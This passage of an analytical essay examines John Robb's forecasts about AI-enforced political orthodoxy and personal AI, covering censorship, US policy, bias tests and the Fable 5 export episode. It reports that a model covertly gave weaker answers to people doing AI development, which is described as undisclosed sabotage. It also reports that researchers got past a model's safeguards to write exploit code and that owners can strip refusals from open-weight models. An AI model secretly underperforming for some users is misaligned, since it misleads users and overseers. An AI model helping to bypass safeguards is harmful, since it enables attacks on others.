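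The models persuaded mainly by making many factual claims, and the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make those claims less accurate. In the most persuasive combination, nearly a third of the claims were wrong. This fits Robb's prediction that an orthodoxy will run "afoul of reality", but it also gives opponents errors to catch. Adapting the arguments to each person added little, so a detailed profile may be much more useful to the minders for punishing people than for changing their minds.

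These results give Robb's warning about the tutor more support than he could offer in 2023. A 16-point change is large for one conversation, and a child would have thousands. But the participants had agreed to talk about politics and heard only one side, while a child would also hear from parents, friends and perhaps a rival chatbot.

### China's working system

China already does much of what Robb predicts for AI training. Since August 2023 its rules have required public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values". A 2024 technical standard calls for developers to write at least 500 test questions that a model should refuse, and the model has to refuse at least 95% of them. The standard also calls for 500 questions on sensitive subjects that the model should answer, and the model may refuse no more than 5% of those, so a chatbot that refuses to discuss China at all would fail.

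In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) put 145 political questions to Chinese and American models. DeepSeek and Baidu's Ernie Bot refused about a third, while OpenAI's and Meta's models refused fewer than 3%. When the Chinese models answered, they wrote less and made more errors. One described Liu Xiaobo, the dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist. Censored training text could explain some of this, but the gap between Chinese and American models was bigger than the gap between questions in Chinese and in English, which suggests that developers had also added restrictions.

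So the technique works, at least on subjects that a government can list in advance. Beijing also has powers that Robb's blue network lacks. It can keep a chatbot off the market, block foreign rivals and punish a company with little interference from the courts. An American government that tried to dictate a chatbot's political opinions would face First Amendment challenges. It could still put pressure on a company or stop buying from it, and the Trump administration has done both.

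### Pressure from the right

On 23 July 2025 Trump signed an order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It cites Gemini's pictures of the Founding Fathers and allows agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. The order forbids developers to manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion), but it names no right-wing dogma.

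The White House budget office implemented the order fairly gently. In guidance published in December 2025, six days before Robb's forecast, it told agencies to write the two principles into contracts, ask vendors for documents about how they built and tested a model, and give users a way to report biased answers. Agencies had until March 2026 to update their procedures. The order covers only federal purchases, but a company that sells the same model to everyone has a reason to tune it for its biggest customer.

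Grok shows how an owner can change a chatbot's political answers without being ordered to. In May 2025 it began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in answer to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's hidden instructions and started publishing them. In July the company told Grok not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims if it could substantiate them. Within days Grok was praising Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler". xAI deleted that instruction, apologised, and blamed old instructions that a software update had restored for 16 hours. The New York Times then put 41 political questions to successive versions of Grok and found that xAI's changes had moved more than half of the answers to the right.

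Robb regards Musk as the main obstacle to AI-enforced orthodoxy, yet the clearest American example of an owner rewriting a chatbot's politics comes from Musk's own company, xAI. The episode also shows that such changes are hard to make precisely, since xAI presumably wanted a blunter Grok and got one it had to apologise for.

The dispute over Anthropic is even harder to fit into a story about the blue network, because a Republican administration punished an AI company for withholding the kind of help that Robb's minders would need. Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* recounts that Anthropic refused to let the government use its AI for domestic surveillance or for certain autonomous weapons. In February 2026 Trump and his defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared the company a threat to the supply chain and barred it from government contracts.

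Robb could reply that the right lacks the shared moral code that would turn such pressure into an orthodoxy. Grok's behaviour that July fits quite well with his view in 2020 that the right's characteristic danger was chaos. But his newer definition relies on surveillance, so a government could build most of the system without a shared code. The evidence supports his warning about the tools much better than his prediction about which party will use them.

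### What the developers publish

Developers answer the charge of bias by publishing tests and rules. In October 2025 OpenAI described a test of about 500 questions on 100 topics, worded from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. It reported that GPT-5 showed 30% less bias than earlier models, and estimated that fewer than one in 10,000 real ChatGPT answers showed any bias. A month later Anthropic released a test that gives a chatbot the same task from opposite political sides and compares the quality of the help. Claude Sonnet 4.5 treated the two sides evenly in 94% of 1,350 pairs of prompts. Grok 4 scored 96%, GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 66%.

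Both companies used AI models as graders, and a grader may share the blind spots of the chatbot it grades. OpenAI's very low figure is hard to reconcile with the 10,007 Americans who found its models the most slanted, although those people judged older models and only on political questions. Anyone can download Anthropic's test and run it on any chatbot. The test also checks whether an answer acknowledges opposing views, so it can catch some omissions that a single user would miss.

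OpenAI also publishes a Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. In October 2026 it reorganised the document around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation and human agency among the others. Models should serve what people value, and ordinarily treat people's instructions as the clearest sign of it. This is nearly the opposite of the AI Robb forecast, which would block unauthorised conversation. But the freedom applies only within firm boundaries set by OpenAI.

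## Robb's case for personally controlled AI, 2023 to 2026

Before Robb called for AI that people could control, he asked Congress to let people own the data that companies use to build it. On 21 September 2021 he testified to the Senate Judiciary Committee's antitrust subcommittee, alongside representatives of Google and Facebook (The Sociable, *Corporations act like feudal lords over big data*, 2021). In his written testimony, *Making Big Data Work for Us* (Robb, 2021), he compared technology companies to feudal lords who farm people for data and keep whatever they build with it. Ordinary people escaped feudalism by gaining the right to own land, and he thought owning their data would free them from this new form of it. He also asked for digital rights, including quick notice and a way to settle disputes when a company bans someone, because he regarded disconnection as "an open-air gulag".

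### Paying people for their data

Robb explained the scheme in written answers to senators, *Questions for the Record* (Robb, 2021). The data of everyone in North Carolina, for instance, would go into a pool, and brokers would compete to sign people up. AI companies would pay to license the data, and the brokers would pass the royalties on to their members. The brokers would have a legal duty to protect their members' data and get the best return on it. Robb wanted to pay people for the pool as a whole rather than for single items because ownership of an item is often unclear, as when one person uploads a picture that another took. He expected the brokers to earn enough to hire lawyers and technologists, who would protect people better than Europe's "overwhelmed bureaucrats".

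Robb thought rights in the biggest AIs could eventually be worth tens of trillions of dollars. Ten trillion would be about $29,000 for each American. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) puts Anthropic's annual revenue rate above $65 billion, but a 10% royalty on that would give each American only about $19 a year.

Royalties wouldn't give people much control either. A parent could collect them from the company behind a child's AI tutor and still have no say in what the tutor teaches. A broker with a very large pool might be able to bargain over that, but then parents would depend on the broker.

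The plan also required a digital identity linking a person's accounts to their real name, typically through government ID. Robb also wanted to keep anonymity, but a register of who owns which account would be very useful to anyone building AI minders.

Robb told Trust Revolution in early 2026 that the senators had laughed at AI as something that didn't exist. Three of them later sent him serious questions about data, but none mentioned AI.

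### Opening the models

By March 2023, four months after ChatGPT appeared, Robb was asking for access to the AI itself. He wrote *AI at the Crossroads*, subtitled "The only safe AI is open source", just after someone leaked the weights of LLaMA, a language model from Meta. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run and change the model. Robb thought the leak made LLaMA "truly open source", although Meta had not licensed it for public use.

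He added an argument from fairness when he spoke to Nate Hagens on The Great Simplification that December. Companies had taken everybody's data to build something extremely valuable, he said, so they should at least open the code and let people see what was going on. He also said people with open alternatives could keep "a degree of sovereignty".

The code would show them less than he hoped, because a chatbot's opinions come from its training data and its raters and are stored in its weights. Nobody can read opinions directly from those billions of numbers, so people have to find them by asking the chatbot questions. Having the weights still helps a lot, because researchers can question the model as much as they like without its maker quietly altering it.

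### Agents that work for their owner

Robb's 2026 argument is mainly about work. He told Trust Revolution that people should build persistent agents, meaning AIs that keep their memory and habits over months and carry out long tasks, and use them to earn money. He said listeners had about ten years before the people who did this pulled permanently ahead of everyone else. He wanted the agents to be as disconnected and locally controlled as possible, because whatever a user teaches a central service will be "siphoned off to the cloud" and used to compete with that user.

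If a tax adviser spends a year correcting an agent's mistakes and the provider trains its next model on those corrections, every rival can rent her expertise. Providers generally promise business customers that they won't do this, but she has to trust the promise, and the terms can change. When Anthropic released its Fable 5 model in June 2026, it began to require that customers' data be kept for 30 days so that it could investigate attempts to get round the safeguards. Anthropic conceded in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that this requirement hurt it with customers.

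Robb (2026) supported the economic argument with a Roman precedent in *The Fall of the Republic*, published that May. After Rome defeated Carthage in the Second Punic War, its richest families bought up the countryside and worked it with slaves. The citizen farmers who had filled the army lost their land, and soldiers became loyal to wealthy generals. Robb expects a "grim hellscape" if a few wealthy people own most of the world's AI workers. He is extending his 2021 argument about land, and now says people need to own the AI workers as well as the data.

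Robb accepts that the AI could run on a private virtual machine, which is a sealed-off part of someone else's server, instead of a home computer, as long as the user controls the machine and nobody takes anything from it. Relying on someone else's server looks risky given his own evidence, since Amazon put Parler offline in January 2021 by refusing to host it.

The podcast's host asked whether Bitcoin, encrypted messages or Nostr, a decentralised social media system, would help against a state with AI surveillance. Robb wasn't sure that most of them would do much, because such a state could clamp down harder than anyone has experienced. The same doubt applies to his own remedy, personal AI. A government that could defeat encryption could also ban unlicensed models or make cloud companies inspect what their customers run, and he didn't explain why a personal AI would survive. A personal AI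 would probably help most before a state had that much control, by keeping conversations off company servers and making a person's income less dependent on one platform.

### Eighteen days without Fable 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to everyone, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected organisations for defensive cybersecurity. Three days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign national used either version, including foreign nationals in the United States and Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it switched both versions off for everyone.

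The government gave two legal grounds, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One was its power to put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was an unacceptable risk that the models would serve military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown thought the models' reported hacking abilities gave that fear some basis, but said it was unprecedented to require a licence for every foreigner in the world. Commerce had previously advised companies that using software remotely was not an export, and Congress was still considering a bill to let the department regulate such use. A customer with employees in Canada sued.

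The order followed a report from Amazon, whose researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find several software flaws and write code to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) described tests in which weaker models found the same flaws. One was Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot, so foreigners blocked from Fable 5 could still have done what the Amazon report demonstrated. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

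In *Locking Down Autonomy*, Robb (2026) named three causes of the restrictions: governments putting national interests first again, rapid gains in AI autonomy, and the chief executives' warnings, which he considers self-serving. He argued that the restrictions were mostly about keeping the benefits of autonomous AI for "incumbent elites". That February, he had himself told Trust Revolution that superintelligence would be a disaster and that anyone who built it should keep it isolated, perhaps on Mars. He distinguishes superintelligence from today's autonomous AI, but the executives he criticises are often talking about superintelligence too.

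The June order is weak evidence of a scheme to protect incumbents, because it took a leading incumbent's newest product off the market and left open-weight models alone. Anthropic's covert limits on Claude Fable 5, three days earlier, support Robb much better. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that the model gave weaker answers to people doing advanced AI development. Anthropic had disclosed this in a 319-page technical document but did not tell users when it happened. It estimated that the limits affected 0.03% of traffic, and it made them visible after a day of protests.

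Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, said the policy strengthened the case that AI safety was hype to justify "monopolistic behavior by labs". Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic could still use its best model for AI research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same. The policy was also an actual example of the hidden limits that Robb fears.

Robb also says the companies want the government's help against distillation, the practice of training one model on another's answers, because restricting it would slow Chinese open-source developers. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*, Anthropic accused the Chinese company Alibaba of trying to extract Claude's abilities this way, through almost 29 million exchanges.

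In his 30 June post, Robb predicted that every Fable 5 user would have to submit ID. The government lifted the controls the same day. Anthropic restored the model worldwide on 1 July and did not mention an ID requirement in its announcement. Mythos 5 came back more slowly, first to American organisations, and Information Age (2026) reported that Australia had regained only Fable.

The government kept some influence. The Center for AI Safety reported that Anthropic had agreed to work with officials on future releases, and that OpenAI had limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Robb was wrong about the ID checks but right that Washington was taking a larger part in deciding who gets the strongest models. Anyone whose work depended on Fable 5 had also lost access to it overnight, which could not have happened with a model on their own computer.

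### What a person can run

To control an AI in Robb's sense, a person needs its weights, a machine to run them on, private storage for the agent's files and memory, and the ability to retune it. The weights are easy to get. Tunguz (2026), an investor, listed several large open-weight releases from July alone, including Kimi K3 from Moonshot and Inkling from the American company Thinking Machines. Nobody can take back a downloaded copy, but it will become outdated, and its owner depends on a company to release a newer model.

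Hardware is the main obstacle. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, or weights. Even at half a byte each, they need about 1,400 gigabytes of memory, which requires a specialised server that costs hundreds of thousands of dollars. A model with 27 billion parameters needs about 14 gigabytes. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, was running one of that size, Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B, on his laptop in November.

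Storage is simple because the files can stay on the same machine. Retuning is practical for small models because the owner can leave the original weights alone and train a small addition to them. In a typical layer, a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers holds 16.8 million weights. Low-rank adaptation instead trains two thin grids, 4,096 by 16 and 16 by 4,096, and adds their product to the original. The thin grids hold 131,000 numbers in total, under 1% as many as the full grid, and one good graphics card can retune a small model. Writing a few hundred good examples for the model to learn from may take longer than the training.

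How far open-weight models trail closed ones depends on the test. Epoch AI, a research group, found in May that the best open-weight models had been four months behind the best closed models on average since January, a gap similar to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. *How far behind are open models?* estimated a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on tests with secret questions, which developers can't train for.

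These figures are all for the best open-weight models, most of which need far more than a laptop, so the models a person can run at home are further behind. The gap hardly matters for a child's tutor, because a model from last year can explain fractions or the French Revolution well. It matters more for Robb's economic advice, since someone using a laptop model to compete for work will face firms that rent the best closed models. A person could rent a server to run a large open-weight model, but would then depend on the server's owner.

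### Slant, misuse and agreement

A downloaded model still has its maker's slant. Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, and Chinese developers have to follow their government's rules on political answers. Owners can retune a model or compare it with others, though they can only correct a slant that somebody has noticed. In February 2025 the search company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained to answer questions censored in China.

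An owner who can remove a model's refusal to discuss Tiananmen Square can usually also remove its refusal to help with a cyberattack, because the two jobs are technically much the same. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) notes that people can remove the safeguards on cyber and biological abilities. Robb's work on Iraq gives a reason to worry about this, because he showed how quickly small groups copy attack methods that work.

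The best reply is that the delay helps defenders. If they get the strongest closed models several months before attackers get an equivalent they can freely modify, they can find and repair many flaws first. This argument is fairly persuasive for software but much less so for biology, because a new vaccine takes longer to make and distribute than a software update. Developers could leave the most dangerous biology out of the training data, which would make that knowledge harder for an owner to restore without making the model a worse history tutor.

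Personal AIs may also tell people what they already believe. Robb told Trust Revolution that parents who want certain religious values or viewpoints in a tutor should put them in. For a child, personal control therefore means control by the parents, and the child may have no more say than with a company's tutor. Adults could also set up AIs to repeat their own views. In Robb's account of networked tribes, people pick out whatever fits a pattern they already hold, and an AI designed to please them would automate that selection.

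Robb could use his argument for many separate experiments, which holds as long as the households differ. But if millions download the same tribe's tutor, they will have adopted an orthodoxy by choice.

Robb also hopes personal AIs will help people trust each other. An AI that knows its owner well could vouch for that person to other people's AIs, using some measure of trust, and millions of strangers could then cooperate like members of a tribe. They might also agree not to deal with people who behave in certain ways. The AI minders he fears would score and exclude people too, though his version would be voluntary and someone shut out of one group could join another. But if most employers and landlords belonged to the same group, being excluded from it would be much like the disconnection he warned the Senate about.
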